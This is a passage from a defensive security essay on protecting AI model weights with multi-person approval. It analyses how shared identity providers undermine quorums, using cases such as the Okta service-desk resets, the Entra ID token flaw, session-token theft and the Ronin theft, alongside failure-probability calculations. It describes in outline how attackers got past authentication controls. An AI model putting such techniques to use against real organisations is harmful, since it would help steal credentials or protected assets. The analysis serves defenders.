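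Okta's *Cross-Tenant Impersonation* (August 2023) warned of attacks on this procedure. Okta is a US company that provides identity services to more than 18,000 organizations. Multiple US customers had told Okta that callers were trying to persuade service desk staff to reset every extra login factor, such as a phone or security key, for highly privileged users. According to CPO Magazine, the calls took place between July 29 and August 19, 2023.

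The callers could get what they needed from the staff of Okta's customers, so they did not have to break into Okta itself. According to SecurityWeek, once they had taken over administrator accounts, they gave high privileges to other accounts and in some cases reset the login devices of existing administrators. They also changed login rules so that users no longer needed a second factor, and impersonated users by abusing a feature that lets one identity provider accept logins from another. One successful call about an administrator could lead to control over many other people's logins.

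This makes administrators' devices at least as important to protect as approvers' devices. An attacker who takes over an administrator's device can reset several approvers' credentials without calling the service desk. Persuading the desk to reset each approver's credentials separately would risk discovery with every call.

A reset is easier for the real approver to notice than the other methods, because the approver's own security key stops working. But an approver on vacation may not try to log in for two weeks. If the attacker adds a second device without removing the first, the approver can keep working as before and will find out only from a notification or by checking the account settings.

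The identity provider normally records each change and who made it, so a company can check resets against genuine requests. *How Cloudflare mitigated yet another Okta compromise* (Zaman, Ferreira and colleagues, 2023) advises Okta's customers to investigate all unexpected changes to passwords and login devices. These checks work best when the company confirms the change with the approver, using contact details that the service desk cannot edit, because a service desk employee who has been deceived will honestly confirm that the request was genuine.

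### Adding accounts to the approver group

An attacker who can add accounts to the approver group in the staff directory can use those accounts to approve requests without impersonating any real approver. The tokens issued to those accounts contain only true information, since the accounts exist and belong to the group. The real approvers' accounts and devices keep working as usual, but the approvers could notice an unfamiliar name on an approved request if the system shows them requests that others have approved.

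A flaw in Microsoft Entra ID, Microsoft's identity provider for organizations, would have let an attacker make such changes in nearly any organization that used it. The security researcher Dirk-jan Mollema found the flaw in July 2025 and described it in *One Token to rule them all* (2025). From their own test account, an attacker could have acted as any user in those organizations, including the Global Administrator, who can create accounts and give them any permission. Mollema could not test the separate versions of the service for national governments.

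MITRE's *CVE-2025-55241* (2025), the official record of the flaw, gives it the maximum severity score of 10. Customers could not have prevented an attack with stricter settings, because the tokens involved bypassed their access policies. Mollema reported the flaw on July 14, 2025, and Microsoft had a fix in place worldwide three days later. Microsoft published its notice on September 4 and told customers they did not need to do anything (SecurityWeek, 2025).

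Microsoft found no sign in its internal data that anyone had abused the flaw, so the case is a near miss rather than a known attack. Customers could only partly check this, because their logs did not record the special tokens or their use to read the directory, including its groups and access policies. An attacker could have studied a company's approvers without leaving evidence in the company's own logs.

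Changes to the directory usually produced a record, but it appeared to show a real Global Administrator making the change. Mollema noticed that these records combined the administrator's login name with the name of a Microsoft product, and published a search for that combination. The search leaves out changes to groups, because some Microsoft products legitimately change groups using the same kind of token. A company that kept its approver list in an Entra group would therefore have needed another check, such as comparing the group with a list stored elsewhere.

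### Taking over live sessions

After a login, the identity provider gives the user's browser a session token, a secret that the browser sends with each later request so that the user does not have to log in again. Anyone who copies the token can continue the session from another computer until it expires or somebody ends it. An attacker who takes over an approver's session gets one approval, but one who takes over the session of an identity provider administrator can get all of them, because the administrator can reset devices and add accounts.

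In 2023, an attacker stole session tokens from Okta's customer support system. Okta's chief security officer, Bradbury (2023), wrote in *Unauthorized Access to Okta's Support Case Management System* that the attacker had access to files there from September 28 to October 17. The files belonged to 134 customers, fewer than 1 percent of Okta's customers. Some were browser recordings that customers had uploaded for troubleshooting, and these contained live session tokens. The attacker used the tokens to take over sessions at five customers.

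The attacker had entered the support system with the password of a service account, which is meant for software rather than a person. An Okta employee had saved the password in a personal Google account, the most likely source of the leak. Krebs on Security (2023) reported in November that Okta had revised its statement to say the attacker also took the names and email addresses of nearly all users of the support system.

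The security company BeyondTrust, one of the five customers, published a detailed account (2023). On October 2, one of its administrators uploaded a recording at the request of Okta's support staff. Within 30 minutes, the attacker was using the administrator's session. BeyondTrust allowed access to the administration website only from company-managed devices, which kept the attacker off the site. But this rule did not cover the interface that programs use for the same tasks. The attacker used that interface to create an account with a name similar to those of BeyondTrust's service accounts.

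BeyondTrust's staff noticed activity from an address in Malaysia where the administrator had never logged in, and disabled the account before the attacker could use it. At Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, the attacker used an open administrator session on October 18 and compromised two employee accounts. Zaman and colleagues write that Cloudflare detected this more than 24 hours before Okta told it about the breach.

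Okta itself took longer. The password manager company 1Password reported suspicious activity to Okta on September 29, and BeyondTrust did so on October 2. For 14 days Okta's investigators missed the attacker's downloads because they were looking at records of files opened from within a support case. The attacker had opened a separate list of files, which produced a different type of record. Okta found the downloads only after BeyondTrust supplied a suspicious network address on October 13.

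Customers were able to raise the alarm because they kept their own records of session activity and monitored those records. A company that relies on its identity provider to report misuse of approvers' sessions may have to wait until the provider understands its own breach. An attacker with a stolen session can approve a request in seconds, even while the real approver is logged in and working normally.

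### What security keys do and do not fix

Companies can prevent some of these attacks by giving every approver a security key. When someone logs in, the key signs a fresh challenge together with the website's address, so a signature given to a fake login page is useless on the real one. An attacker who has only the employee's password cannot log in. Cloudflare credits its hardware keys with stopping an attack that followed an earlier breach at Okta, in January 2022.

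But the key usually proves the approver's identity only to the identity provider. In the arrangement NIST describes, the approval service receives the provider's token but never the key's signature, so if the provider reports that an approver touched a key, the service cannot verify this.

Microsoft advised investigators of the SolarWinds campaign to look for logins marked "MFA requirement satisfied by claim in the token". MFA, or multi-factor authentication, requires more than a password to log in. The mark means that the cloud service accepted the token's claim that the user had passed MFA. Some organizations' tokens routinely include this claim, but at other organizations it may be a strong sign of an attacker. A forged token can therefore claim that a user logged in with a security key when nobody used the key.

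Security keys also do little against the other methods. An attacker who controls device registration can replace the approver's key, and a new account in the approver group can have its own valid key. BeyondTrust's administrator used FIDO2, the standard behind most security keys, but the stolen session still worked because the login was already complete. The key did help BeyondTrust's investigators quickly rule out a fake login page as the source of the stolen token.

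Requiring approvers to touch their security key again for every approval gives better protection against stolen sessions. When the attacker tried to open BeyondTrust's main Okta page, Okta required another check and the attacker did not get in. However, if the identity provider verifies the touch, an attacker with the provider's signing key can still forge the result. Companies should still give approvers security keys, but a separate system must also verify the security keys' signatures to protect against a compromised provider.

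### What a quorum with a shared provider still stops

Official advice issued after an attack on the US medical technology company Stryker illustrates both the value and the limit of an ordinary approval rule. The attack disrupted Stryker on March 11, 2026. A week later, CISA (2026) confirmed that it had affected the company's Microsoft environment and urged other organizations to strengthen the systems they use to manage computers and phones. According to a Cisco Talos analysis cited in TechTarget's *CISA urges companies to bolster Microsoft Intune systems after Stryker cyberattack*, the attackers had probably reached the console of Intune, Microsoft's device management product. They then used its built-in remote wipe feature to erase devices.

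The scale of the attack is uncertain. McCann (2026), in *Stryker Cyberattackers Used Microsoft Intune to Wipe Thousands of Devices*, reports that a group called Handala claimed to have wiped more than 200,000 systems and taken about 50 terabytes of data, but Stryker said its investigators had found no indication of data theft. CISA's alert does not explain how the attackers got in, so the case is not evidence of a compromised identity provider.

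In an alert, CISA recommended Multi Admin Approval, an Intune setting that requires a second administrative account to approve sensitive changes such as wiping devices, installing applications or scripts, and changing administrators' roles. With this setting on, an attacker who steals one administrator's account can no longer wipe a company's devices with that account alone. But in the same alert, CISA recommended using Entra ID to control who can take privileged actions in Intune. If both administrators log in through Entra, an attacker who can forge its tokens or create administrators there can also supply the second account.

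Device management also matters because anyone who can use it to install scripts on all the approvers' computers may be able to interfere with every approval. Requiring two administrators for such changes is therefore useful even to a company that verifies its approvers separately.

A quorum with a shared identity provider still stops a lone insider, such as a researcher who wants to take the weights to a competitor, because that person has only one valid login and must persuade colleagues to approve the request. It does not stop an insider who administers the identity provider and can create the missing approvals. A company that counts how many people could obtain its weights without help should include these administrators, even if none of them works on AI.

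A quorum also stops an attacker who has taken over one account. Microsoft told the Cyber Safety Review Board that it believes Storm-0558 compromised an engineer's device before Microsoft bought the engineer's company in 2020. In 2021 the group captured the engineer's authentication token and used it to enter Microsoft's corporate network as that employee. If a weight store had required two other people to approve access, the engineer's identity would not have been enough. The group also looked for information about identity systems. Microsoft suspects that this intrusion is connected to the later theft of the signing key but has no direct evidence. A quorum can delay an attacker at this stage, which gives defenders time to find the stolen account before the attacker reaches the identity provider.

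Honest mistakes are probably more frequent than either kind of attack. Barrett and colleagues ask engineers to consider how many of their hand-typed commands are one typing or copying error away from an outage. An engineer might enter the wrong data center in a request to copy weights, or choose the full model instead of a small test version. A colleague who reads the request can catch the error even if both of them logged in through the same provider, because a real second person is still reviewing it.

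## Calculating what a quorum is worth when approvers share systems

A company can estimate how much protection a quorum gives in two steps. First, it counts how many separate things an attacker would have to compromise to get a false quorum, meaning k approvals that the real approvers did not give. Then it estimates how likely those compromises are. If the count is one, the company knows before estimating any probabilities that adding approvers cannot remove its weakest point.

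### Mapping what each approver relies on

He and Yu (2026), in *The Illusion of Independent Quorums*, describe a way to do the counting. They study groups of reviewers, which can be AI agents, programs or people, that approve changes to computer systems. Their measure is the smallest number of underlying faults that together reach enough reviewers to authorize a change. If three of five reviewers read the same outdated data, for instance, one fault can defeat a 3-of-5 rule. The method also works for verification paths, with compromised systems and administrators in place of faulty data:

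1. For every approver, list the identity provider, the device fleet, the software that manages the fleet, the network, the approval service, the administrators of all these systems, and the recovery route, which is whoever can replace a lost login device.
2. For every item on the list, write down what controls it. The administrators of the device management software may log in through the same identity provider as the approvers, for example. He and Yu describe two data services that look separate until someone notices that both read from one database.
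3. Set aside the items that can block an approval but not produce one. An office network that carries only encrypted connections usually belongs here.
4. For each remaining item, count the approvers whose approvals it could supply.
5. Look for a single item that supplies k approvals, then for pairs of items, then for sets of three, and stop at the first size that works.

Any item that can supply k approvals by itself is a single point of failure. In the following example, approvers A, B and C use Windows laptops, D and E use Macs, and a different product manages each fleet.

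| Dependency | Approvals it can supply | Under 2-of-5 | Under 3-of-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity provider | All five | Enough alone | Enough alone |
| Any one administrator of the identity provider | All five | Enough alone | Enough alone |
| Service desk that replaces login devices | All five | Enough alone | Enough alone |
| Approval service | All five | Enough alone | Enough alone |
| Windows management software | A, B and C | Enough alone | Enough alone |
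| Mac management software | D and E | Enough alone | Needs one more approver |
| One approver's account and device | One | Needs one more approver | Needs two more approvers |

Raising the quorum from two to three removes only one of the six single points of failure. Adding a second identity provider would still leave the approval service and the Windows management software as single points of failure, so the company has to work through the whole list.

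He and Yu prove that a quorum of any size can have a single point of failure, and that adding approvers without raising k, the number of approvals required, never increases the number of compromises an attacker needs. They also prove that discovering another shared cause can lower this number but never raise it, so the count from an incomplete map is a best case. If no item supplies more than r approvals, the attacker needs to compromise at least k/r items, rounded up. A company has to keep every item below k approvals to ensure that no single compromise is enough.

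Lun, Kolte and colleagues (2026), in *MIRROR*, reach a similar rule for messages between AI agents. Their system sends each message over several routes, and the receiver accepts the version that most routes deliver. Five routes through one provider give no protection if that provider is compromised, but five routes split 2-2-1 across three providers can survive the compromise of any one of them. The same split would work for approvers under a 3-of-5 rule. It would fail under 2-of-5, because a compromised provider with two approvers could supply both approvals. Lun and colleagues also warn that two suppliers may resell the same infrastructure, which merges two groups into one without the customer knowing.

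### The chance of a false quorum with one provider

Let p be the chance that an attacker fully compromises a particular approver within a year, and q the chance that an attacker compromises the shared identity provider. Then:

**Chance of a false quorum = q + (1 − q) × P(at least k of n)**

The first term covers the years in which the attacker controls the provider. In the remaining years, the attacker has to compromise at least k of the n approvers one by one. The binomial formula gives the chance of compromising exactly i approvers:

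**P(exactly i of n) = C(n, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ**

C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i people from n. Adding the results for every i from k to n gives P(at least k of n).

This example uses illustrative values of p = 2% and q = 1%. Under 2-of-5 there are ten possible pairs, so the chance that the attacker compromises exactly two people is 10 × 0.02² × 0.98³, or 0.376%. The chance of compromising three or more adds 0.008%, for a personal term of 0.38%. Including the provider brings the total to 1.38%.

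Under 3-of-5, the personal term falls to 0.0078%, about a fiftieth of its previous value. The total falls only to 1.01%, because the provider's 1% is unchanged. Requiring a third approver cuts the total risk by about 27%, and requiring a fourth would cut it by less than a hundredth of a percentage point more. The provider's risk would be as low as the approvers' under 3-of-5 only if attackers compromised the provider about once in 13,000 years.

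Adding approvers without raising k increases the risk. Under 2-of-10, the attacker can choose from 45 pairs, and the total rises to 2.6%.

### Adding a second system or dividing the approvers

Suppose that each approval must also pass a second, independent verification system, with the same 1% chance of compromise. An attacker who controls one system can no longer approve anything without the other. The chance of losing both is q², or 0.01%, and this replaces q in the formula:

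**Chance of a false quorum = q² + (1 − q²) × P(at least k of n)**

The total risk becomes about 0.39% for 2-of-5 and 0.018% for 3-of-5. Requiring a third approver now cuts the risk by about 95%, compared with 27% before. A company with one shared provider should therefore add a second system before raising the quorum.

The second system does not have to be as secure as the first. If its yearly chance of compromise were 10%, the total risk for 3-of-5 would be 0.11%, about a ninth of the risk with one provider. *Asynchronous Authentication* (2023) reports a related result for sets of login credentials. In its example, ordinary credentials have a 1% chance of being lost and a 1% chance of leaking, and adding two keys that leak 30% of the time lowers the chance that the whole arrangement fails by about a factor of ten.

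A company could instead divide the five approvers into a pool of three and a pool of two, give each pool its own provider, and require one approval from each. An attacker gets an approval from a pool by compromising its provider or any of its members:

- Pool of three: 0.01 + 0.99 × (1 − 0.98³) = 6.82%
- Pool of two: 0.01 + 0.99 × (1 − 0.98²) = 4.92%

Multiplying the two gives about 0.34%. This is slightly better than 2-of-5 with two systems, because only six of the ten pairs include someone from each pool. But the attacker can also combine one provider with one person from the other pool, and these combinations account for more than a quarter of the total.

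Requiring one approval from each pool is essential. If the company divided the approvers between two providers but accepted any two approvals, either provider could supply a quorum by itself. The total would be 2.37%, which is worse than keeping everyone on one provider.

### The chance that too few approvers are reachable

All these safeguards can also block legitimate work. Suppose each approver is unreachable 10% of the time. A 2-of-5 rule then blocks 0.046% of requests, a 3-of-5 rule 0.86% and a 4-of-5 rule 8.1%. The next table also assumes each identity system is down 0.1% of the time.

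| Arrangement | Fewest compromises needed | False quorum, per year | Too few approvers, per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-of-5, one provider | 1 | 1.38% | 0.15% |
| 3-of-5, one provider | 1 | 1.01% | 0.96% |
| Any two of five, providers split 3-2 | 1 | 2.37% | 0.07% |
| One from each pool, one provider per pool | 2 | 0.34% | 1.30% |
| 3-of-5, providers split 2-2-1 | 2 | 0.15% | 0.91% |
| 2-of-5, two systems for every approval | 2 | 0.39% | 0.25% |
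| 3-of-5, two systems for every approval | 2 | 0.018% | 1.05% |

The last two columns use different units, so they can't be added or compared directly. At 100 requests a year, 3-of-5 with two systems would delay about one. The second system adds only about 0.1 percentage points to the chance of a delay, since most delays come from people being away. The pools cause more delays than 2-of-5 with two systems because the smaller pool has only two members, and sometimes both are unreachable.

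*Optimal Threshold Signatures in Bitcoin* (2025) chooses the threshold k to minimize the sum of the expected losses from theft and from the owner being locked out. The best threshold depends on how quickly the attacker's and the owner's chances of access fall as k rises. Some precautions, such as keeping keys at another site, lower both chances.

Bitcoin owners who lose too many keys may lose their money for good. A company that cannot reach its approvers usually loses a few hours, but it cannot undo a theft of the weights. This favors a higher k for weights, at least for rare operations such as copying them in full.

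Absences can also coincide. Five approvers in one office have the same public holidays and sleep at the same time, so the real chance of a blocked request may be well above the figures in the table. Lun and colleagues point out that ordinary outages use up the same safety margin as attacks. Under 3-of-5, if one approver is on vacation and an attacker locks another's account, the next absence stops all approvals. The company may then be tempted to use emergency access, which could have been the attacker's goal.

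### Assumptions and common-cause failure

The figures for false quorums depend on several assumptions:

- An attacker who controls the provider can supply every approval and can always file a request.
- An attacker who has fully compromised an approver can pass every check in that person's name, including the second system's.
- All approvers are equally easy to compromise.
- Compromises that happen in the same year overlap in time. This overstates the risk for a company that finds and repairs them within days.
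- The company has no other single point of failure. If the approval service had a 0.5% yearly chance of compromise, the total for 3-of-5 with two systems would rise from 0.018% to 0.52%.
- The compromises are independent, so one does not make another more likely.

Independence is probably the least realistic of these. Reliability engineers have the same difficulty with backup equipment, because one cause, such as a design flaw or a maintenance mistake, can disable several parts at once. They call this a common-cause failure. The simplest way to calculate its effect is the beta-factor model, which a risk assessment handbook from the US nuclear regulator, the NRC, sets out as follows:

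**Q = (1 − β)Q + βQ**

Q is the total probability that one component fails. A fraction β of that probability comes from events that disable every component in the group at once, and the rest comes from failures of that component alone.

Suppose β is 10% for the five approvers, perhaps because one attack could reach all their laptops. Of each person's 2% chance of compromise, 0.2 percentage points now come from an event that compromises all five at once. The personal term for 3-of-5 rises from 0.0078% to 0.21%, a factor of about 26. With two independent verification systems, the total rises from 0.018% to 0.22%.

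The two verification systems may also share a cause of failure, such as an administrator who manages both. In the next table, β applies to the systems and the approvers remain independent.

| β between the two systems | Total for 2-of-5 | Total for 3-of-5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (independent) | 0.39% | 0.018% |
| 1% | 0.40% | 0.028% |
| 10% | 0.49% | 0.12% |
| 50% | 0.88% | 0.51% |
| 100% (the same as one system) | 1.38% | 1.01% |

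Partial independence still helps a good deal. If β is 10% for both the approvers and the systems, the total for 3-of-5 is 0.31%. This is 17 times the total for full independence, but less than a third of the total for one provider with independent approvers.

The beta-factor model assumes that a common cause either disables the whole group or has no effect, so it cannot represent management software that reaches only three of five approvers. The NRC's risk models use the alpha-factor model, which has a separate fraction for events that disable exactly one component, exactly two, and so on. The multiple Greek letter model adds parameters to β, such as γ, the chance that a cause shared by two components also disables a third.

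Alpha factors come from records of equipment failures, and a company is unlikely to have comparable records for its approvers. The NRC considers the beta-factor model useful when such information is limited. A company can try several values of β and see whether any of them would lead it to choose a different design.

Separation seems to reduce common-cause failures. In a preliminary review of 341 such failures recorded between 1989 and 2021, the NRC found that only about 10% involved similar components in different reactor units. But different equipment can contain the same weak part. In 1998, the packing failed in both motor-driven and turbine-driven pumps at the Sequoyah nuclear plant. The NRC also notes that a different manufacturer does not necessarily mean a different design, so a company that buys a second identity system from another vendor could still get the same design.

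Reactor parts also differ from approvers in that usually nobody is trying to make them fail together. An attacker who tricks one approver will try the same trick on the next, and may look for something the approvers share. A value of β based on accidental failures could therefore be too low for attacks.

### Programs that failed together

Even systems with no visible connection can fail together. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Engineers had proposed running several such programs and accepting the majority's answer, assuming the programs would rarely be wrong at the same time.

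Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification without discussing the work with each other. Each program used simulated radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. After each program passed 200 acceptance tests, Knight and Leveson ran it on a million random cases and compared its results with those of a well-tested reference program.

Of the 27 programs, 23 were correct in more than 99.9% of cases, and six of those never failed. Yet two or more programs failed on the same input 1,255 times, while the test statistic implies about 126 such cases if failures had been independent. On two inputs, eight programs failed together.

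The programmers made some of the same mistakes without copying from each other. Four assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is the same as comparing the angles, which is true in exact arithmetic but not with a computer's limited precision. More than one forgot that three points can lie on a straight line in two different ways. Programs from both universities shared faults, so separating the teams had not prevented common mistakes.

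Knight and Leveson concluded that voting may be less reliable than the theory predicts, not that it is useless. They also wrote that their result might not extend to other programs. Two recent experiments with AI-written programs support both points.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI coding agents. They found 429 cases in which programs failed together, compared with the 115 expected if the programs had failed independently. Even so, majority voting among three programs reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131 in a million cases.

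In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) tested programs from twelve AI models on 224 problems. Voting among three programs achieved 43% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, and voting among five achieved 44%. When all the programs came from the same model, the figure was below 30%.

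These percentages apply to programming errors and cannot be used as values for an approval system. But they show why a company should not assume that two verification systems are independent just because different teams built them. Both teams could misunderstand the same part of a login standard, for example. Testing both systems with the same wrongly issued tokens would help reveal such shared errors.

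### The Ronin theft

The 2022 theft from the Ronin Network involved a quorum with a shared dependency. Ronin handled cryptocurrency for the online game Axie Infinity. Withdrawals required signatures from five of nine validators, which are computers that hold private keys and approve transactions. On March 23, an attacker used five of the keys to forge two withdrawals. According to Ronin's *Community Alert* (2022), the attacker took 173,600 ether and 25.5 million USDC, a cryptocurrency tied to the dollar. Together they were worth roughly $600 million.

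The game's developer, Sky Mavis, ran four of the nine validators. Ronin's later account of the attack, *Back to Building*, explains that the attackers deceived one Sky Mavis employee with targeted messages. They used that person's access to enter the company's systems and reach its four validators, which left them one signature short.

The fifth signature came from the validator of Axie DAO, which Fortune (2022) describes as a decentralized autonomous organization associated with the game. In November 2021, Sky Mavis asked Axie DAO for help with a heavy load of users, and Axie DAO allowed Sky Mavis to sign various transactions on its behalf. The arrangement ended in December, but nobody withdrew the permission. Once inside Sky Mavis, the attacker could use that permission to get Axie DAO's signature.

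Sky Mavis's systems could supply all five signatures, which made them a single point of failure. A list of who owned the keys would have missed this, because it would have shown that an attacker needed to compromise one other validator as well as Sky Mavis. When a company maps its own approvers, it should therefore include old permissions, delegated accounts and anything else that can approve on someone's behalf.

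Sky Mavis had no proper system for tracking large withdrawals and discovered the theft six days later, after a user could not withdraw 5,000 ether. The FBI attributed the attack to the Lazarus Group, which is based in North Korea.

Ronin's operators had chosen a threshold of five because some validators fell behind the network or got stuck while synchronizing. After the theft they raised it to eight. At that threshold, an attacker with Sky Mavis's four keys and the old permission would have needed three more validators. But two unavailable validators would now block a withdrawal. If each validator were independently unavailable 10% of the time, withdrawals would be blocked 0.09% of the time under 5-of-9 and 22.5% of the time under 8-of-9.

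Ronin's operators also blamed the small number of validators and planned to increase it to 21, then eventually to more than 100. More validators make a higher threshold practical, because a few can be unavailable without stopping withdrawals. But adding validators does not help by itself, as He and Yu's result on adding approvers shows. If the threshold had stayed at five and Sky Mavis had kept its four keys and its old permission, the same attack would have worked against 100 validators.

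## Verifying approvers through independent systems

A second verification system lowers the risk of a false quorum only if it does not fail along with the first. Two verification paths are independent if each still verifies approvals correctly when an attacker fully controls the other. Suppose an attacker can sign tokens, reset login devices and edit groups at the company's identity provider. If those abilities alone can make the enforcement point accept an approval that an approver never gave, her second path is not independent of the provider.

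Wu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Who Can Make the Action Happen?*, name four ways in which a second component can fail to add any separation. For approvals, they translate into four questions about an attacker who controls the first system:

- Can the attacker change the second system's rules, for instance by adding a name to its list of approvers?
- Can the attacker produce everything that the second system accepts as proof?
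- Can the attacker switch the second system off?
- Can the attacker reach the weights by a route that avoids the second system?

If any answer is yes, the two systems do not count as separate. Wu and colleagues, who work for the security company Havenlon, applied their method to one of the company's designs. The normal route to a protected action required five separately controlled parts of the system, but a route through certificate replacement required only three. A company should therefore ask the same questions about its procedure for replacing credentials as about its normal login.

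A check that looks independent can fail if it relies on the same system as the approvals. In May, Amazon's cloud computing business, AWS, began requiring a six-digit code from approvers who vote on access to certain protected backups (AWS, 2026). AWS sends the code to the email address registered for the approver in IAM Identity Center, its login service for companies. An attacker who controls the approvers' records there may be able to change the address. If the company's email uses the same identity provider as the approvals, the attacker can open the mailbox and read the code. The code does help against someone who has stolen only an approver's session.

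### A second identity provider

A company can have some of its approvers sign in through a second identity provider. It would take these steps:

1. Choose a provider from a different supplier and appoint administrators who have no rights in the first provider. They must not sign in to the second provider's administration pages through the first.
2. Create accounts in the second provider for the approvers who will use it, and for nobody else.
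3. Record in the approval service which provider vouches for which approver.
4. Set the quorum so that neither provider can satisfy it alone.

Developers can easily get the third step wrong. NIST warns that a relying system must never process a user's identifier without considering which provider issued it. If the approval service checks only the name in a token, it will accept tokens that the first provider issues for the second provider's approvers.

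For the fourth step, a 3-of-5 quorum needs either the 2-2-1 split across three providers described earlier or, if there are only two providers, a rule requiring at least one approval from each.

A company can set up AWS's approval product in this way, at least partly. AWS's *What is Multi-party approval?* lists the operations the product covers, which all concern backup vaults and payment encryption keys. The product therefore can't control access to the weights on a running server, but it could protect a backup of them, because one of the operations gives another account read-only access to a backup vault.

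AWS's *Terms and concepts for Multi-party approval* describes how an administrator invites a team of approvers and sets the number who must agree. Once everyone has accepted the invitation, any change to the team needs the team's approval. Each request stays open for 24 hours, and not responding counts as a rejection. When enough people approve, AWS automatically carries out the operation with the requester's permissions.

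A company can connect only one source of identities to the product, so it cannot split a team of approvers between two providers. AWS's *Set up Multi-party approval* strongly recommends connecting an external identity provider to Identity Center. Otherwise, an Identity Center administrator could change the approvers' passwords and pose as them. Following this advice transfers that power to the external provider's administrators. If the company connects its usual identity provider, an attacker who controls that provider can still supply every approval.

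For recovery after a serious attack, AWS describes a stronger arrangement. The company creates a second AWS organization, a separate group of accounts with its own administration. It manages the approval team there and shares the team with the account that owns the backups. In a guide on its storage blog, AWS advises using a different supplier for the second organization's identity provider, and notes that this provider needs to include only the approvers. An attacker who controls the company's main identity provider then can't use it to approve requests.

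This arrangement is meant to keep backups available when the main organization is compromised, and it protects less completely against theft. All the approvers still share one provider, though a different one. The account that requests access also belongs to the second organization. A company should have the people who use that account sign in some other way, because an attacker who controls the approvers' provider could otherwise both file a request and approve it. Both organizations also run on AWS, and AWS's *Multi-party approval for logically air-gapped vaults* says that approval teams can exist only in its Northern Virginia region. An outage there could delay approvals everywhere.

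Microsoft's backup product comes closer to requiring two systems. Microsoft's *About Multi-user authorization using Resource Guard* describes a backup administrator, who manages the backups, and a security administrator, who owns a separate object called a Resource Guard. To perform a protected operation, such as switching off the safeguards against deletion, the backup administrator needs permission on both the backups and the Resource Guard. The security administrator grants a temporary role on the Resource Guard, the backup administrator performs the operation, and the security administrator then withdraws the role.

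Microsoft offers three levels of isolation between the backups and the Resource Guard. The weakest puts both in one subscription, the next puts them in separate subscriptions in the same tenant (an organization's own directory in Entra ID), and the strongest puts them in separate tenants. Microsoft states that, with separate tenants, someone with stolen credentials from the main tenant cannot perform a protected operation unless a security administrator in the other tenant approves it. In a test, Journey of the Geek's *Protecting Azure Backups with Resource Guard* (2022) confirmed that a backup administrator could not change a backup policy without signing in to the second tenant and having permission there.

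This design has no quorum, because one security administrator can approve a request alone. The temporary role allows a type of operation for a period of time, so the backup administrator can perform more operations than the one they described. The security administrator also needs a real account in the second tenant, because a guest account would sign in through the person's home tenant and bring back the shared dependency.

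Two Entra ID tenants also share a supplier, so one flaw can affect both. In 2025, Dirk-jan Mollema found a flaw in Entra ID that would have let an attacker act as any user in nearly any tenant, so it could probably have defeated even Microsoft's strongest level. Using identity providers from two different suppliers would have been safer.

The approval feature in Google Workspace, Google's office software, has no such separation. Google's *Multi-party approval for sensitive actions* explains that a second administrator must approve certain changes, such as turning off two-step login for the whole company, but both administrators belong to the same directory. A super administrator, the most powerful role, can turn the feature off or let other administrators review requests, and neither action is on Google's list of those that need approval. One stolen super administrator account may therefore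 be enough to get around the rule. Google Cloud's *Authentication and authorization guidelines* recommend the feature to stop attackers who take over one administrator account from locking out the others. It is useful for this, but it would not protect weights from an attacker who controls the directory.

A second provider requires a subscription, a few days of setup and some regular attention from people who don't run the first one. That attention is probably the hardest part for a small company, where the same two or three engineers may run everything.

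### Keys registered at the enforcement point

The company can also have the enforcement point verify each approver directly. Every approver gets a security key, and the enforcement point stores the matching public key in its own list. When an approver agrees to a request, their security key signs a challenge that the enforcement point created for that request. The enforcement point checks the signature against its list. An attacker who controls the identity provider can still sign tokens in the approver's name but cannot produce this signature.

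NIST describes a similar arrangement, which it calls a bound authenticator. The relying system manages the key, and users must both present a valid token from the identity provider and prove that they hold the key. NIST requires a phishing-resistant method, which rules out passwords, and does not let two users share a key.

NIST also describes a weaker arrangement called a holder-of-key assertion, in which the token identifies the key that the user must have. NIST says the relying system should trust this reference only as much as the rest of the token. If the identity provider alone decides which key belongs to which approver, an attacker who controls the provider can name their own key. The arrangement can still work if a separate authority issues certificates that link keys to people and the relying system checks them.

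Registration is the most delicate moment. NIST allows two methods:

- **Issuing the key directly.** An administrator of the relying system confirms the approver's identity by independent means and provides the key. In NIST's example, the approver comes in person and signs in at a workstation with a token. The administrator hands over the key, and the approver uses it to sign in there.
- **Trusting the first key.** The user signs in with a token and then presents a key of their own. The relying system accepts it and requires it from then on. The user has five minutes at most to finish.

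The second method is not independent, because an attacker who controls the identity provider on the day of registration can register a key in the approver's name. A company with only a handful of approvers should register their keys in person. It should also check that nobody can make the system accept a new key on trust by removing an approver's last one.

NIST's rules cover logging in, but approving a request needs further safeguards. The approver should touch the security key again for every approval, so that a stolen session is not enough to approve a request, and the signature should cover the request's details. The key store must also check the signature itself, instead of relying on the approval service to report that two people agreed, as it did in the ordinary approval described at the start. If the approval service checks the signatures and passes on only the result, anyone who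 controls that service can still fabricate approvals.

This arrangement protects against a stolen token-signing key, a deceived service desk, a false member of the approver group and a stolen session. Most security keys have no screen, so malicious software on the approver's computer can defeat the arrangement by showing the approver one request and sending the key another to sign. Anyone who can edit the list of keys at the enforcement point can also defeat it. The arrangement is inexpensive, requiring only two security keys per approver, a registration meeting and some software development. It is usually the best choice for a company that adopts only one of the arrangements in this section.

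### A co-signer for the same person

OpenPubkey, an open-source design, lets approvers keep their usual login while a separate service confirms each person's identity. It builds on OpenID Connect, the protocol behind buttons such as "Sign in with Google".

In an ordinary OpenID Connect login, the user's browser or program sends the identity provider a random value, and the provider includes this value in the signed token. OpenPubkey uses the value to carry something more useful:

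1. The user's program creates a new pair of keys, one private and one public.
2. It includes the public key in the value that it sends to the identity provider.
3. The provider checks who the user is and signs a token that contains the value. The token now links the user's name to the public key.
4. The user signs messages, such as approvals, with the private key.
5. The recipient checks the provider's signature on the token and the user's signature on the message.

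OpenPubkey requires no changes by the identity provider. But Heilman (2023), in *OpenPubkey (Augmenting OpenID Connect with User held Signing Keys)*, points out that an attacker who obtains the provider's signing key could link their own public key to somebody else's name. To prevent this, OpenPubkey adds a second party called the MFA-Cosigner, which checks the same user with its own multi-factor authentication and signs a separate statement about them. The recipient requires both statements. Heilman writes that the system therefore remains secure if either the provider or the co-signer is compromised, as long as the other is not.

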